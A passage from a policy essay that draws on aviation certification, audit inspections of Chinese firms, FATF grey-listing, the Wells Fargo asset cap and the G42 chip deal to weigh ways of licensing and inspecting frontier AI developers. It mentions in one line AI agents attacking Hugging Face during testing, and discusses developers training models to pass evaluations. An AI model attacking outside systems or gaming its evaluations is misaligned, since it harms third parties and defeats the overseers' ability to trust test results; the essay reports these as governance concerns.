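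In April 2023 the lower house of Mexico's Congress approved reforms by 470 votes to none, according to the Cámara de Diputados (2023). The *Decreto por el que se reforman, adicionan y derogan diversas disposiciones de* (Diario Oficial de la Federación, 2023) wrote into statute the autonomy that AFAC had held by decree since 2019. It also listed the agency's powers, which include issuing binding technical rules, closing unsafe airfields and imposing penalties. On 12 September the president also put AFAC in charge of accident investigations and medical checks on aviation staff, a change the FAA had requested, according to a legal notice from Ibero, a Mexican university. Mexico regained its Category 1 rating on 14 September, almost 28 months after losing it. American experts had visited several times to help, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation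 Safety Status* (2023).

The threat to the airlines' growth moved a divided legislature to a unanimous vote, but it may not have fixed the regulator for good. One deputy had warned that without money the law would leave Mexico in Category 2, yet the September decree, Diario Oficial de la Federación's *Decreto por el que se reforma el diverso por el que se* (2023), ruled out any extra funds for the new duties. The FAA had already downgraded Mexico in 2010, after which Mexico passed reforms, regained its higher rating and then lost it again.

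American airlines could add routes to Mexico throughout, and President López Obrador hinted that business interests were involved. The FAA has a good answer to that suspicion, because it tests countries against ICAO's standards and not its own. But the U.S. government also uses access to its market for openly commercial purposes. The U.S. Department of Transportation threatened a joint venture between Delta and Aeromexico over Mexico's treatment of American cargo airlines in *Order 2025-7-12* (2025). Some researchers want to certify countries' oversight of AI in a similar way. A government that did so while its own companies competed abroad would need an equally neutral standard.

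### Do the ratings make flying safer?

The EU goes further than the FAA and bans airlines from its airspace. According to the European Commission, it can ban all of a country's airlines if the country's regulator is inadequate, including those that don't fly to Europe, as a warning to travellers. Travel Tomorrow recently reported that 154 airlines were on the banned list, 126 of them from 16 countries with inadequate regulators. Only 8 per cent of people surveyed said they would still book with a listed airline.

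A ban immediately costs an airline its European sales. The American freeze costs an airline little at first, but more each year as competitors expand. It has little effect on an airline that had no plans to grow.

There is good evidence that governments respond to this pressure, but much less that it reduces deaths. The European Commission's *Evaluations show EU aviation safety legislation on the right track* (2019) concluded that the list gives other countries a strong incentive to improve, though the Commission was judging its own policy. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, studied 80 cargo carriers that had come under EU safety measures and also appeared in reports on arms trafficking. Regulators later withdrew the certificates of 53 of them, but some might have lost them without the EU measures.

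In a policy statement in the Federal Register (2022), the FAA reports that two-thirds of the regulators it first assessed had deficiencies, while 90 per cent of rated countries were in Category 1 by 2022. The FAA offers no comparison group. It also removes countries from the list when they have had no air links or significant contact with it for some time, and this alone could raise the percentage. For example, if 60 of 100 rated countries are in Category 1 and 30 of the other 40 drop off the list, the share in Category 1 rises from 60 to 86 per cent although no country has improved.

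The closest thing to a direct test compares ICAO's member states. It uses negative binomial regression, a method suited to counts of rare events, and finds that compliance with the standards is associated with fatality rates. But national income and population are also associated with fatality rates, and a rich country can afford both better inspectors and newer aircraft, so the comparison can't show that a downgrade saves lives. *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia* has a stronger design, difference-in-differences, which compares changes in an affected group with changes in an unaffected one. But it measures how Malaysia's 2019 downgrade affected the economy, not safety.

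### Boeing's employees as inspectors

The FAA rates other countries' regulators, but it relies heavily on manufacturers' own staff to check American aircraft, an arrangement known as delegated oversight. Since 2009 Boeing has run and paid a unit of employees who examine designs and finished aircraft on the FAA's behalf. By 2019 the unit had about 1,500 members, supervised by an FAA office of about 45 people. Delegation saves public money and uses the people who know the aircraft best.

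Self-inspection failed badly with the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The House Transportation Committee investigated for 18 months and published its final report in September 2020.

The committee found that Boeing had withheld important information. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and he judged the result catastrophic. Boeing assumed in its safety case that pilots would respond within four seconds, and it didn't tell the FAA about the session. Boeing also learned in 2017 that a warning light for sensor disagreement did not work on most MAX aircraft. At least one employee with delegated authority knew this, but the FAA learned of it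 only after the first crash.

In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training airline pilots need. The group then left MCAS out of its report. A jury later acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged. Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

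In a 2016 internal Boeing survey of employees who acted for the FAA, 39 per cent of respondents had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA's own specialists did not always provide a check, because their managers had sometimes overruled them after Boeing objected.

After the second crash, China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019 and the EU did so on 12 March, before the FAA followed on 13 March. European officials did their own review before they let the aircraft fly again. Each country's right to refuse an aircraft therefore protected its passengers from a mistake by the manufacturer's home regulator.

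Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and those employees may speak to the FAA directly. Managers who interfere with them risk fines. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the related safety reviews. OpenAI's terms for Apollo, with their list of approved employees, are much weaker on this point.

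The new law did not end the pressure. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing, partly because an employee had pressed a member of the inspection unit to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had found the plane non-compliant. That month the FAA still let Boeing resume the final sign-off of some MAX aircraft, in alternate weeks. Government inspectors had done all of the sign-offs for almost six years.

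### A cap on production

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died, but investigators found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. On 24 January the FAA announced that it would not let Boeing increase MAX production, which in practice limited the company to 38 aircraft a month when it had been aiming for about 50.

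The FAA needed no new law because it can attach safety terms to a production certificate, and it can amend, suspend or revoke the certificate. Boeing receives most of an aircraft's price on delivery, so a suspension would have quickly cut off much of its cash.

The FAA gave Boeing 90 days to write a plan for fixing its quality problems. It then tracked six measures, including rework hours, parts shortages and worker proficiency. In October 2025, after inspectors had reviewed the production lines, the agency raised the production limit to 42 planes a month. Boeing planned to increase production to 47 a month in 2026.

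The cap cost Boeing less than it would seem from these numbers, because for more than a year Boeing could not have built 38 a month anyway. In 2024, when it had a seven-week strike, it delivered 265 aircraft of the 737 family, or 22 a month. It reached 38 a month around May 2025, so the cap held back output for about five months before the FAA raised it. If Boeing could have built four more aircraft a month in that time, at roughly $50 million each, the cap delayed about $1 billion in sales.

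Even so, Boeing obeyed a limit that did not apply to Airbus, its only large rival. It complied even though *r* was zero in the inequality from the opening section, because the FAA could have imposed a far greater loss with near certainty. No regulator has comparable power over an American AI developer. The cap was also easier to accept than a capability limit would be, because it restricted how many copies of an approved design Boeing could make, not what it could design next, and Boeing knew which measures it had to improve.

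### What a licence for AI models would need

Aircraft regulators check designs against agreed standards. A failure that would destroy a large airliner must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test for that long, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion. Boeing's MCAS flight-control software relied on one sensor, which the rules would not have allowed if Boeing had classed an MCAS failure as catastrophic.

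AI evaluators have no agreed failure rate and no separate parts whose failure rates they can multiply. They can run trials, but 3,000 random trials without a failure show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. To show that it is below one in a million, they would need about three million trials without a failure, and the model would have to behave in tests as it does in use.

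A developer can also make a model more capable after training by giving it tools, memory or more computing time per task, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*. In his example, a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model makes repeated attempts at each task. A licence for the weights alone would not cover these gains.

Aircraft designs also change, and a manufacturer can exploit that. Boeing certified the MAX as an amendment to a 737 approval from 1967, which let older rules apply to some parts of the aircraft. An AI developer would have a similar reason to call a new model an update, particularly under rules like the EU code's exemption for similarly safe models.

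| Aviation | Equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|
| Agreed minimum standards | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and required safeguards, that several governments accept |
| An approved design | A record of the weights, tools, safeguards and maximum computing time per task |
| New approval for major changes | A list of changes, such as further training, that require new tests |
| An experimental certificate for test flights | Permission to use a model inside the company before release |
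| Officials who can overrule company inspectors | Government testers who can run the model and talk to staff in private |
| Power to ground aircraft | Power to suspend a model, as the European Commission can in the EU |

Boeing needs a certificate to fly even a prototype (fourth row), whereas a licence required only to release AI models would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face during testing.

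Standard tests would become less reliable once companies learned to train for them. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market in which evaluators kept their test questions secret. Secrecy narrowed the gap between a model's score and how well it satisfied users on most tests, but the gap widened on a few. Because the companies and customers were invented, this is only weak evidence that a licensing body should keep some tests secret and not rely on those tests alone.

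Aviation's timetable is the hardest part of its system to apply to AI. Certifying the MAX took about five years from Boeing's application, and a wait that long would amount to a ban on an AI model that is out of date within months. A regulator that had to decide in weeks would probably ask the developer's own staff to do most of the checking, as the FAA did at Boeing. If they missed something, the regulator could suspend a model running on the developer's servers within hours, but it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

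## Finance: delisting, blacklists and a cap on growth

Financial authorities can cut a company off from money, so they seldom need to recall a product. American regulators used that threat to get inspectors access to the files of Chinese accounting firms, which China had largely withheld for more than ten years.

### Opening the files of Chinese auditors

A company that sells shares in New York must publish accounts audited by a firm registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron. The PCAOB inspects each firm at least every three years, or every year if the firm audits 100 or more listed companies, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). Inspectors choose some of the firm's audits and read the working papers, which record what the auditor checked and concluded,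 but they don't redo the accounts.

China gave legal reasons for objecting. Its authorities invoked state secrets laws, as DLA Piper (2022) explains, and the working papers on a state oil company might well contain details of reserves or government contracts. A securities law in force since March 2020 also barred foreign regulators from gathering evidence directly in China and anyone there from giving them documents without official approval, so an accounting firm in Shanghai could not obey both countries.

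In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. If the PCAOB could not inspect a company's auditor for three years in a row, the company's shares had to stop trading in the United States. About 200 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, faced removal (Prentice, Yu and Heavey, 2022, *Chinese firms avert delisting as U.S. audit watchdog gets full inspection access*). Beijing was refusing the inspections, but the companies would be delisted for it. The act also left American officials little room to back down, because the years counted automatically once the PCAOB reported that it lacked access.

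The two governments reached an agreement on 26 August 2022 but described it differently, as Mondaq's *U.S. And Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement On Access To Audit Materials* shows.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of audits | The PCAOB alone decides | The two sides coordinate inspection plans in advance |
| Working papers | Inspectors see them complete and without redactions | Chinese regulators obtain them and pass them on |
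| Interviews | Inspectors have direct access to the firm's staff | Chinese regulators take part |

Both accounts could be accurate. An inspector can read a complete file that came through a Chinese official, but the official then knows exactly what the inspector read. Five state-owned companies had begun to leave the New York exchanges shortly before the agreement, which may have removed some of the files Beijing most wanted to protect.

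The PCAOB tested the agreement between September and November. More than 30 of its staff worked in Hong Kong over nine weeks, according to the PCAOB (2022). If all of them had stayed throughout, they would have worked about 1,350 person-days, roughly as many as METR's six people at Anthropic would work in a year. The PCAOB staff inspected eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and pursued separate investigations. The sample included state-owned companies and sensitive industries that China had put off limits. On 15 December the PCAOB announced that it had chosen the audits without Chinese input, read every paper unredacted, kept what it needed and interviewed everyone it asked for.

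Erica Williams, who chaired the board, said only the 2020 act had made full access possible. She had reason to please Congress, but the timing supports her, because a 2013 agreement had not achieved that. Orrick's *PCAOB Secures Complete Inspection Access to Audits of Chinese Companies* (2022) explains that the decision restarted the countdown to delisting. Two weeks later Congress cut the deadline from three years to two, so China would have less time to bargain if it blocked access again.

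In its final reports, published in May 2023, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. The auditors had signed off without enough evidence, but the companies' accounts were not necessarily false. The deficiency rate was about twice the rate across all PCAOB inspections that year, though the PCAOB had also found many deficiencies in its first inspections in other countries.

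### Has the access lasted?

The PCAOB kept using its access after 2022. In November 2023 it announced penalties against firms based in China. In July 2025 it barred a Hong Kong firm, Centurion ZD, and its only partner over audits that included Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025). The fine was only $75,000, but a barred firm can no longer audit companies listed in the United States.

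By early 2026 American officials were less confident. Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told senators that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). Atkins did not present this as a finding, but it is plausible, because a government can allow every formal inspection and still discourage accountants from writing down anything sensitive.

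The SEC removed four of the five board members of the PCAOB, the American audit inspectorate, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. A CLS Blue Sky Blog post raises the suspicion that PCAOB inspectors are under pressure to overlook faults at the largest American firms. In November 2026 the PCAOB set up five enforcement units, including one for international work and another called "super intelligence", according to Bramwell (2026), in *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*. The delisting clock starts only when the board reports that China has broken the agreement, so the new units won't help much if the board is unwilling to report it.

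The PCAOB's inspectors examined the auditor's work and saw the audited company's secrets only where the auditor had recorded them. An AI agreement could copy this feature by having international inspectors review an AI evaluator's files without access to the model's weights. The inspectors would still depend on the evaluator to have seen and recorded the right things.

### How the grey list works

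The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, but they are not legally binding. Teams of experts visit a country and review its laws and practice, and the members then decide whether to put it on a public list. The "blacklist" is for countries that don't cooperate, such as Iran and North Korea, and members call on banks to take special measures against them. The "grey list" is for countries that have promised to fix serious faults, and members don't call on banks to stop doing business there.

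Banks may do so anyway. A bank's own regulator can penalize it heavily for handling criminal money. In 2012, HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion over failures that included letting Mexican drug cartels launder money. When a country joins the list, a cautious bank checks customers there more closely. If the extra checks cost more than a small account earns, the bank may close the account. Companies in the listed country then find it harder to receive payments or borrow abroad.

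Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, calls this market enforcement. It needs an assessor that banks trust and countries that compete for foreign money. She found that listing moved bank resources away from the named countries and led significantly more of them to outlaw terrorist financing. According to a UCLA summary of her later book, local banks that lose business help bring this about by pressing their own governments for new laws.

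### How much does listing cost?

After a country is gray-listed, its capital inflows might fall for unrelated reasons. A banking crisis, for instance, could both expose weak controls and frighten investors. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, tried to remove such influences with a statistical method called lasso.

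They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 and had 2,842 possible control variables, far too many for an ordinary regression. Ordinary regression chooses coefficients β that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible. Lasso adds a charge for every coefficient, so it minimises

(1/*n*) Σ(*yᵢ* − *xᵢ*′β)² + λ Σ|β*ⱼ*|

Here *y* is capital inflow as a share of GDP, *x* is the set of controls and λ sets the size of the penalty. A variable that improves the predictions too little to offset its penalty gets a coefficient of zero and drops out. Kida and Paetzold ran lasso once to find what predicts capital inflows and again to find what predicts listing. They kept every control that either run selected, then estimated the effect of listing by ordinary regression. Without the second run, the regression could leave out a cause of listing that the first run dropped, which could make the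 list look more harmful than it is.

They estimated that inflows fell by 7.6 per cent of GDP (95 per cent confidence interval 4.6 to 10.5 per cent) over a window of three quarters on either side of the announcement. With one quarter on either side, the estimated fall was 4.8 per cent. Listings made up only about 0.7 per cent of the observations, so a few unusual countries could greatly affect the estimates.

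A newer study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), estimates a much smaller fall in inflows, of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. It also compares flows just before and just after the list came out and finds a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points, which is harder to attribute to a slow decline in the economy. Countries recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after leaving the list. For a country with a GDP of $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, the older estimate means losing $1.9 billion of inflows in a quarter and the newer one $325 million to $650 million.

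Some researchers doubt that listing does financial harm. Case-Ruchala and Nance questioned the market explanation in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (2021). In later tests they found no significant link between listing and bank lending, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. They point out that banks have many competing lists to consult and can buy detailed profiles of individual customers, which are more informative than a country's name. On this view, governments change their laws because they *believe* listing will hurt them.

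The newer evidence that grey-listing does some harm to countries is fairly good because it uses the exact dates of the announcements, but the harm is probably well below the Fund paper's main estimate. If governments comply largely because they believe listing will hurt them, the grey list's influence is also more fragile than it looks, since a government that ignored the list and lost little would show others that they could do the same.

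### Would a grey list work on AI developers?

A grey list of unsafe AI developers would need companies to enforce it, as banks do in finance. Ansari describes proposals for cloud providers, which rent out computing power, to do this by checking who their customers are, keeping records and cutting off customers that break the rules.

This could work on a small developer that rents all its computers. A bank drops a customer in a listed country because the account isn't worth the trouble, but a frontier developer may be a cloud provider's largest customer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also invested in Anthropic or OpenAI, so cutting off a developer they had invested in would hurt their investment as well as their cloud revenue. Google trains its own models in its own data centres, so no outside provider could refuse it.

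A list of countries would have a similar weakness. In 2016 FATF's assessors found that the United States did too little to record who really owns its companies, but FATF has never put the country on its grey list. Banks that need dollars can avoid a small country much more easily than they can avoid the United States.

### A ceiling on Wells Fargo

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, could punish Wells Fargo directly, without relying on other banks' caution. To meet sales targets, thousands of Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts or other products without customers' permission from 2002 to 2016, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Feds lift Wells Fargo asset cap penalty imposed after fake account scandal*. On 2 February 2018 the Fed barred the bank from growing its total assets beyond their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion, though it could keep taking deposits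 and making loans.

In *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's strategy of putting growth ahead of risk management. It made every director sign the order. Wells Fargo would also replace four directors that year, although the order did not require this, as Paul, Weiss' *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo* points out.

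To remove the cap, the bank had to strengthen its board's oversight and its risk controls, then pass a review by an outside firm. Wells Fargo had 60 days to submit its plans and said it was confident of meeting the order's terms (Wells Fargo, 2018), but removing the cap took more than seven years. The outside firm's approval was necessary but not sufficient, as the Fed also examined the outside assessments and made its own before lifting the cap on 3 June 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025). It kept the rest of the order in force until March 2026, when the bank had completed two outside reviews and shown that its improvements worked in practice (Federal Reserve, 2026).

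At first the cap looked cheap. *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues* (Schroeder and LaCapra, 2018) reported that the bank expected to lose $300 million to $400 million of profit in 2018. That was less than 2 per cent of its 2017 profit of about $22 billion. But a fixed ceiling costs a bank more as its competitors grow. If Wells Fargo would otherwise have grown by 4 per cent a year and earned half a cent of profit on each extra dollar of assets, the profit it gave up would have risen every year.

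| Year of the cap | Assets the bank did without | Profit lost that year |
|---|---|---|
| First | $78 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Fourth | $331 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Seventh | $616 billion | $3.1 billion |

At these invented rates, the cap cost about $12 billion over seven years, so each year it gave management a stronger reason to fix the bank than a single fine of the same size would have.

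A regulator could set a similar ceiling on an AI developer's total computing power and raise it only when outside reviewers and officials were satisfied with the company's controls. This would be closer to a capability limit than the cap on Boeing's output is, because a developer short of computing power would struggle to train a much larger model. It would also be easier to evade than a cap on a bank's assets, which appear in audited accounts every year. An AI company could rent computers through a partner or learn to train the same model with less computing power.

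Like Boeing, Wells Fargo accepted a limit that didn't apply to its competitors, because its regulator could have imposed something worse. A long cap would be much harder for an AI developer to survive. A seven-year cap would probably put a frontier developer out of business, and a regulator that knew this might never impose one.

### Examiners who stay inside the bank

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US government agency that supervises national banks, also assigns a permanent team of examiners to each of the largest. The examiners read internal reports, question managers and test the bank's controls. Federal law entitles them to examine all of the bank's affairs, and the bank cannot choose or dismiss them. METR's staff do some of the same things at Anthropic, but at the company's invitation.

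The examiners' findings are confidential, like INPO's reports on nuclear plants, and a bank is not allowed to publish its own rating. A bad rating could start a run on the bank.

The OCC's own review in 2017 found that by early 2010 its examiners at Wells Fargo knew of about 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices. They questioned management but did not follow up properly. The scandal became public through a *Los Angeles Times* investigation in 2013 and fines in 2016. More access would not have helped, because the examiners already had the information they needed.

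People who work beside a company's managers for years may start to see things as the managers do, or hope to work for them. Bank regulators therefore rotate the heads of examination teams, and senior examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. AI evaluators need similar rules at least as much as bank examiners do, because the companies they assess are the best-paying employers in their field.

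### Who pays the auditor?

The OCC charges the banks it supervises compulsory fees, with a surcharge for poor ratings, so a bank can't punish a harsh examiner by withholding money. A company that hires its own auditor can threaten to hire another. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and collapsed after Enron did. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the case as a warning to AI evaluators.

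A large auditor isn't safe from client pressure merely because it has many clients. Enron supplied well under 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the Houston partners who handled the account depended on it far more than the firm did. Accenture's reported contract with Anthropic, at $200 million a year, could create the same problem for the team that works on it.

The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, on 473 plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The researchers kept the existing system for a random half of the plants and changed the rules for the others.

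| | Existing system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who pays? | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A central pool, at a fixed fee |
| Does anyone repeat the measurements? | Rarely | Yes, at random, soon after the audit |
| Does accuracy affect pay? | No | Yes, in the second year |

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain by careless measurement. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so better auditors alone do not explain the improvement.

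The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The regulator had not tightened its limits, but owners could no longer count on a false report. The experiment changed several rules together, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the central pool alone. An AI fund that copied the pool but left out the repeat checks might achieve much less.

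### A common fund for AI evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year at the spending levels Koivula and Tlaie used. That would cover at least one high-level audit of each contributor, according to Brundage and colleagues' estimates. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, move assessors between companies and give assessors a protected way to report interference.

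Assigning assessors at random would be harder than in Gujarat, because only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model and a developer will want to know who is coming before it opens its systems. The fund could let each company exclude assessors for stated security reasons, then choose at random from the rest. A second team can check test results by running the same model on the same tasks, but repeat checks are less practical for a judgment about whether managers take warnings seriously.

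Evaluators can depend on developers for access as well as money. Even METR, which takes no payment, needs a developer's permission to work inside the company, and an AI company can deny access to a critical evaluator much as an Indian factory could withhold next year's fee from an auditor. A common fund would therefore do little unless the companies also had to admit whichever evaluators it sent.

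The PCAOB already runs on a common fund, so no company can punish an inspector by refusing to pay. Its levy for 2026 was $306 million, of which listed companies owed $280 million and brokers the rest, according to the SEC (2026). But the SEC sets the levy, and it cut the 2026 levy by 18 per cent after replacing most of the PCAOB's board. Pooled funding protects inspectors from the companies they check, but not from a government that wants less scrutiny of those companies.

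### Listing as leverage over AI companies

Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was preparing to go public and might file in the second half of 2026. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had hired lawyers to prepare for an IPO that could come in 2026. Altman has since said it would be unwise for OpenAI to go public, ABC Color reported, so the company may not need the stock market soon.

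Listing on a stock exchange would bring some outside scrutiny without any new law. A listed company must publish audited accounts and describe its main risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. A developer that claimed in its prospectus to have passed an independent safety audit would have to prove it if challenged. But the financial auditors who check a company's accounts don't check its AI models, and the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, inspects only those auditors.

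After Enron, Congress made the stock exchanges refuse any company whose board lacked an independent audit committee, and companies that wanted to stay listed set one up. Congress could also make listing depend on a similar committee for AI safety, which the White House accord already calls for, and on an auditor whose work federal inspectors can check. The exchanges would find it hard to impose these requirements without Congress. In December 2024 a federal appeals court struck down Nasdaq's board diversity rule because the SEC had no authority to approve it, and a rule on AI audits might fail for the same reason.

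A listing rule would also cover Alphabet and Meta, so OpenAI and Anthropic could accept it without falling behind them. It would miss companies that raise their money privately or abroad, such as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax, which went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

Delisting is a less believable threat against these companies than it was against the Chinese ones. Millions of American pension accounts hold Alphabet shares, and no regulator would want to make those shares hard to sell because of a dispute over an auditor. Blocking a new listing would hurt far fewer people. Regulators therefore have the most leverage before a developer goes public, provided it needs the money.

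## Advanced chips in exchange for oversight

Even a developer that never sells shares to the public needs chips. Training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors working together, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Governments can license the export of those chips, so they could approve exports only to companies and countries that accept inspectors. The United States has already made a partial deal of this kind with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi.

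### A short list of suppliers

Nvidia designs most of the AI chips that developers buy. Google and Amazon design their own, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the leading American designs, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can supply. Belfield points out that one to three companies carry out many of the steps in this supply chain, while each item under the main nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He and his colleagues estimated that fewer than one in 400,000 chips is among the most advanced AI chips. Officials could therefore monitor those chips closely without disrupting the trade in chips for cars and phones.

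Frontier clusters need so many chips that a developer can't build one without these suppliers. In October 2025 Amazon said that the cluster it had built for Anthropic held nearly 500,000 of its own chips. G42 is building a campus in Abu Dhabi that should eventually draw 5 gigawatts. It planned to start with 200 megawatts and add 200 to 500 megawatts a quarter, according to a January 2026 interview relayed in Il Denaro's *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA*. Even at the faster rate, G42 would need deliveries for more than two years, and a supplier could stop them at any point.

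That threat could be much stronger than a fine. In the opening section's invented example, the chance of a $1 billion penalty had to be above 37 per cent for a company to accept a demand that bound none of its rivals. If losing its chip supply would cost the company $10 billion, any chance above 3.7 per cent would be enough.

### What G42 gave up

G42 is less independent of its government than Anthropic or OpenAI. An Emirati state fund owns part of it, and the UAE's national security adviser chairs it. American officials worried that G42's Chinese partners would gain access to American technology. In late 2023, the company announced that it was cutting ties with Chinese technology firms and selling its Chinese investments, according to *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42* (Middle East AI News).

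The following April, Microsoft (2024) announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. The two companies also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". The governments are not parties to it, although both helped to shape its terms.

Microsoft has publicly described what the agreement covers but not its detailed terms. The Financial Times, Bloomberg and the New York Times reported some of the best-known concessions, as relayed by SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024) and Fast Company Middle East.

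| Subject | What the companies or American officials announced | What the press added |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese equipment | G42 would move to non-Chinese technology | G42 agreed to strip out Huawei's equipment |
| Business in China | G42 would sell its investments there | G42 reached an understanding with the US Commerce Department in 2023 to scale back |
| Customer checks | Both companies would meet or exceed American standards | No detail |
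| Security | The same promise for cyber and physical security; G42's data platform would move to Microsoft's cloud | G42 says it has safeguards against diversion of chips and unauthorised remote access |
| Reporting | The Commerce Department made it a condition of G42's chip approval in November 2025 | No detail |
| Outside verification | Microsoft says its compliance system draws on "auditing standards" but names no outside auditor | No detail |

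The White House liked the deal because it displaced Huawei, according to *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024). The agreement also covers "responsible AI", but no known term lets outsiders test G42's models or limits what G42 may train. The deal is therefore good evidence that a company will change its suppliers and security to get chips, but not that it would accept a safety audit.

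### What G42 received

The first export licences went to Microsoft, for its own data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Microsoft says that licences from the Biden administration let it install the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips there. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more.

An A100 can do about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that. At that rate, if Microsoft used all 81,900 A100 equivalents to train one model, the training run would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 11 days and the Illinois threshold of 10²⁶ in just under four months. Microsoft says it uses the chips to give customers access to existing models, but the licences covered enough computing power for large-scale training.

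G42 waited longer. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved its purchase of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. The UAE's ambassador announced the first shipments of Nvidia chips in May 2026, according to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026).

Two months later the US government stopped requiring licences for G42 and its cloud division, Core42. Under the rule, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the exemption expires on 6 April 2027. If the companies have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply again to keep their status. The rule does not explain what becoming a U.S. company would involve, and the clause baffled export-control experts, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026).

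Most public evidence on compliance comes from people with a stake in the deal. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, calls its security arrangements the "gold standard" and promises to keep them now that licences are unnecessary. The Commerce Department has an export control officer in the UAE and would probably not have relaxed the rules if it had found serious violations. But the July rule also rewards the UAE for its help during the war with Iran, so the relaxation doesn't prove that G42 kept its promises. The rule sets no technical security conditions for the new shipments, although general bans on dangerous uses and users still apply.

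G42 may refuse to go further. It sells "sovereign AI", meaning computing power that foreign governments can use without coming under American law, and it could hardly keep selling that if it became an American company. The UAE also has leverage because it has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to an American company, but G42 has not said publicly that it will sell.

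### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

The US government alone decides whether G42 qualifies for chips, and it can reverse that decision for reasons unrelated to safety. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would tie such decisions to international standards, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty ties nuclear exports to safeguards. Its members would not export large quantities of advanced chips to any state that lacks a certified system for regulating frontier AI.

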